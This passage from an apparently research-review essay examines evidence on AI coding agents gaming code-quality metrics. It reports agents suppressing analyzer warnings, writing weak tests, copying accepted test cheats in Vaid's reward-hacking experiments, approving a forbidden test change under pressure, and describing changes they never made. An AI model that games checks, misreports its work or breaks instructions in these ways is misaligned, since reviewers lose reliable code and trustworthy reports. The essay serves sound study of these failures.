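In an earlier study, *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo revise Python files that the analyzer CodeQL had flagged. They gave the model each rule's recommended fix. It wrote ten revisions of each file, and their system, CORE, kept those that CodeQL passed. Fifteen developers reviewed 2,397 of these revisions and rejected 1,321, or 55%.

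That figure is far above any plausible rate of gaming. The researchers told reviewers to reject a revision if they were unsure about it, or if it made unrelated changes such as renaming a variable or adding a print statement. They did not count how often each reason applied. They describe two kinds of bad revision. Only the kind that gets past CodeQL without properly solving the problem resembles gaming. The other kind fixes the reported problem but changes how the program behaves elsewhere.

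Even those need not be deliberate attempts to satisfy the analyzer, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was never told which of its revisions had passed. CORE kept every revision without a finding, including any that evaded the analyzer by chance as well as real repairs. A developer who generates many versions and selects the one with the best score can therefore end up with gamed code without any deliberate gaming by the developer or the model.

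The reviewers also found at least one acceptable revision for 71% of the files. The model that wrote the revisions and GPT-4, which CORE used to rank them, are both now several generations old, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about current agents. The gap between what passed the analyzer and what the reviewers accepted is the more lasting result.

### Agents designed to suppress findings

Some developers deliberately design agents to suppress certain warnings. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a system that first decides whether a SonarQube warning is false. It considers whether the rule applies, whether the developer might have violated it deliberately, and whether the code could be fixed without breaking the program. A second agent then repairs the code if the warning was judged valid, or otherwise suppresses the warning, usually by adding the comment "NOSONAR"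 to the line.

The researchers ran CodeCureAgent on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. It judged 304 false and suppressed them. Before accepting any edit, the system checks that the project still builds, that the warning is gone and no new one has appeared, and that all tests pass. A correctly placed suppression comment meets these conditions whether or not the warning was false, and 303 of the 304 suppressions passed. Those 303 count towards the system's headline success rate of 96.8%.

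One of the researchers inspected 291 warnings, one for each rule in the sample, to check whether the suppressions were justified. CodeCureAgent had judged 100 of these to be false positives and was wrong about 19. It was wrong about only 5 of the 191 it judged valid, so most of its errors were suppressions of warnings about real problems. Because the inspected warnings give rare rules as much weight as common ones, the error rate across all 304 suppressions could be higher or lower than 19%.

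Liargkovas and colleagues found that roughly a quarter to a third of the human suppressions they examined hid real problems, but their study and the CodeCureAgent study define a false warning differently. CodeCureAgent's figure also relies on the judgement of one person, who helped develop the tool.

These 19 suppressions were probably mistakes rather than gaming. In 11 of the 24 misjudgements of either kind, the model's conclusion contradicted what it had found in the code. The agent that judges a warning does not have to repair it, so it gains nothing directly by dismissing a difficult one. However, it considers whether a repair would break the program, so a difficult repair could still make it more likely to call the warning false.

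A repair can also be hard to tell from gaming. In one case, CodeCureAgent added limits to protect a program from maliciously compressed files. Two tests then failed because their data exceeded the new compression limit, so the agent raised the limit until they passed. The agent's first limit may have been too strict for normal files, or the agent may have weakened the protection to pass the tests.

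*AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type information to old software. When they can't clear a type error without changing how the program behaves, they insert a suppression comment. If the error points to a bug, the comment marks it for a person to review. Otherwise, it explains why the code is valid. Unlike most suppressions written by people, these comments record a reason, but they lower the error count as much as a repair would.

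*WhatsCode* (2025) describes an AI system at WhatsApp whose goal is to reduce the number of style and quality issues that analyzers report in the company's code. The model rewrites only a short piece of code around each issue and can request a few predefined changes elsewhere, such as a new import, so it cannot exclude files or change the analyzer's settings. It could in principle still add a suppression comment to the code it rewrites, but people review its changes before they enter the main code.

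AI assistants also commonly add suppressions that nobody asked for, according to the documentation for the *lazy ignores linter* in thai-lint, a code-checking tool. The linter reports any suppression that lacks a written justification, with a message that a human must approve the exception. The tool's makers give no figures, so their account is closer to the first-hand stories about human teams than to a measurement.

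### Traces in agents' pull requests

There appears to be no published count of analyzer suppressions in agents' pull requests. The nearest evidence comes from TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. A TypeScript programmer can give a value the type "any", which makes the checker accept almost anything done with it. Agents use "any" and other features that bypass type checks more often than human developers do. Project maintainers nevertheless accept agents' TypeScript pull requests at 1.8 times the rate for human developers' pull requests. An agent might use "any" to clear an error, or because it can't work out the right type.

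Weak tests seem to be very common. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 test-file changes in pull requests by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit ones. They warn that a quality gate that checks only whether a change includes test files will overestimate how well the code has been tested.

The 80.2% figure probably overstates how common empty compliance is. A change to a test file may only adjust the setup for existing checks. Tests can also leave their checking to a shared helper function. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares tests in agent-supported and human pull requests, classifies such tests as having no explicit check. The figure is also hard to interpret without the same count for human-written tests.

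Comparisons with human developers show smaller differences. Milanese (2026) found that signs of poor test design were about as common in pull requests people made with agents as in those made without them. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of a program like those Mockito creates, compared with 26% of other test commits. Within the same repositories, the figures were 36% and 28%. Mocks have legitimate uses, but a test that replaces too much of the program may check little of the real code.

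Tests written by coding agents usually don't raise coverage, though one would expect them to if the agents were writing them to game that metric. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents had changed both code and tests, and found that the agents' tests raised coverage in only 35.9% of those in Java and 22.5% of those in Python. Coverage had plenty of room to rise in the Python projects, where existing tests ran just 27% of the lines that agents had changed.

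*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for every AI assistant studied, more than 15% of commits added at least one static-analysis issue, and that 24.2% of the tracked issues remained in the code. If agents were good at hiding findings, there would be fewer for researchers to count.

These results fit careless work better than gaming. They don't rule out gaming in projects with strict quality gates, because the studies pool many repositories and the agents in most of them may have had no quality target.

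### When another agent's shortcut succeeds

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy shortcuts from one another. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. Vaid forbade them to get around the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model.

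When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two smaller open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

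Agents also cheated more when they knew exactly how to pass. Vaid told some lone agents that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams that had neither this information nor any earlier work to copy, 4 of 68 cheated. This information made passing the tests an explicit target, though it did not permit cheating. The result is the clearest sign in these studies that stating a target can itself lead agents to use a forbidden method.

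Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better, provided it came before the system accepted the cheat.

Vaid's experiments can separate copying from mere similarity, unlike the data on GitHub streaks, because otherwise identical agents read different records. But the agents had no honest way to pass, rather like Basten and colleagues' students with impossible deadlines, whereas most quality findings can be fixed honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how readily cheating spreads rather than how often it would start in a working team.

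Pressure from a person can have a similar effect, even on a model that resisted its teammates' example. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a single run in which a colleague pressed Claude Opus 5.5 to approve disabling a test that was delaying a release, saying that the team had done this before and nobody had noticed. Opus refused, but then approved a narrower change that disabled only the failing check, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. The check was faulty, so a human team might have called this a justified exception.

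### How agents' incentives differ from those of human teams

People who game a metric usually have something to gain, such as a bonus or, for the Microsoft engineer who inflated token use, a safer job. An agent has no salary or career, and its behavior depends on its instructions, the material it reads and its earlier training, which may have rewarded shortcuts. Removing a bonus can weaken a developer's motive, but an agent may keep a habit from training even after the target is taken out of its instructions. Wynter's agents removed the most features when they had no findings to clear, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of paid employees would not predict.

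Joos and colleagues report that CodeCureAgent averaged 2.9 cents and 4.4 minutes per warning, including the warnings it suppressed. At that rate, the 300 findings that took a person 50 hours in the earlier debt-ratio example would cost less than $9 and take 22 hours, or much less time if several agents worked at once. In Wynter's experiment, turning on the deletion check raised the average cost of a run by 3 to 5 cents for the two smaller models and by 51 cents for Fable.

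A shortcut therefore saves very little, and the agent doesn't benefit from the saving. If such savings were the main reason for gaming, agents would do far less of it than people. But agents still removed features, which suggests that models can produce short solutions for other reasons, perhaps because training made such solutions more likely or because the instructions seemed to call for them.

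A new developer may need months to learn which settings hide a warning, but a model has probably seen the syntax for suppressing warnings in every common analyzer, because public code and documentation are full of it. However, agents usually start each task without any memory of the last. Vaid found that agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely than others to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. A human team can pass on its tricks for years, but agents need a shared record to do so. A repository full of old suppressions could serve as that record.

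Human gaming also varies from person to person, whereas thousands of companies may use the same model. If that model tends to delete awkward features, it can do so at about the same rate in all of their projects, even if the companies have no contact with each other. A single update to the model could reduce this tendency everywhere, which no training course could do for human programmers.

An agent has less reason than a developer to fear discovery, because it loses nothing when a reviewer rejects its work and its next session normally won't know about the rejection. Information about penalties can still affect it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and that the cheater had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

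For agents, then, the reviewer has to stop bad changes rather than deter them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in repositories with both human and agent contributions, other AI agents were the only reviewers in 58% of the agents' pull requests that received a review. People took part in the other 42%, only slightly below the 47% for human developers' pull requests. Some maintainers also read code without commenting, which the study could not count.

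Reviewers can usually rely on the agent's description of its work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found a serious mismatch between the description and the code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. In the most common kind, the description claimed a change that the agent had not made. However, a description can match the code and still omit that a suppression was unjustified.

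Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can record every command an agent runs and then repeat the same task with a single sentence changed. A developer would remember the first attempt. Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Vaid's agents often wrote that they copied an earlier cheat because it had been accepted. But Vaid warns that written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour, so it is more like an interview than a direct record of motive.

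No published study appears to have given human developers and AI agents the same code, target and opportunities to game that target. Studies that compare their pull requests come closest, but people choose which tasks to give to agents and often edit the results, and the developers' and agents' changes may face different checks. Researchers could run a controlled comparison with Wynter's 25 defective pull requests, giving developers and agents the same findings and instructions and turning the deletion check on for half of each group. Reviewers who did not know who had written each change would then count the removals. Both groups would need a compiler and tests, and the developers would need a reward large enough to matter.
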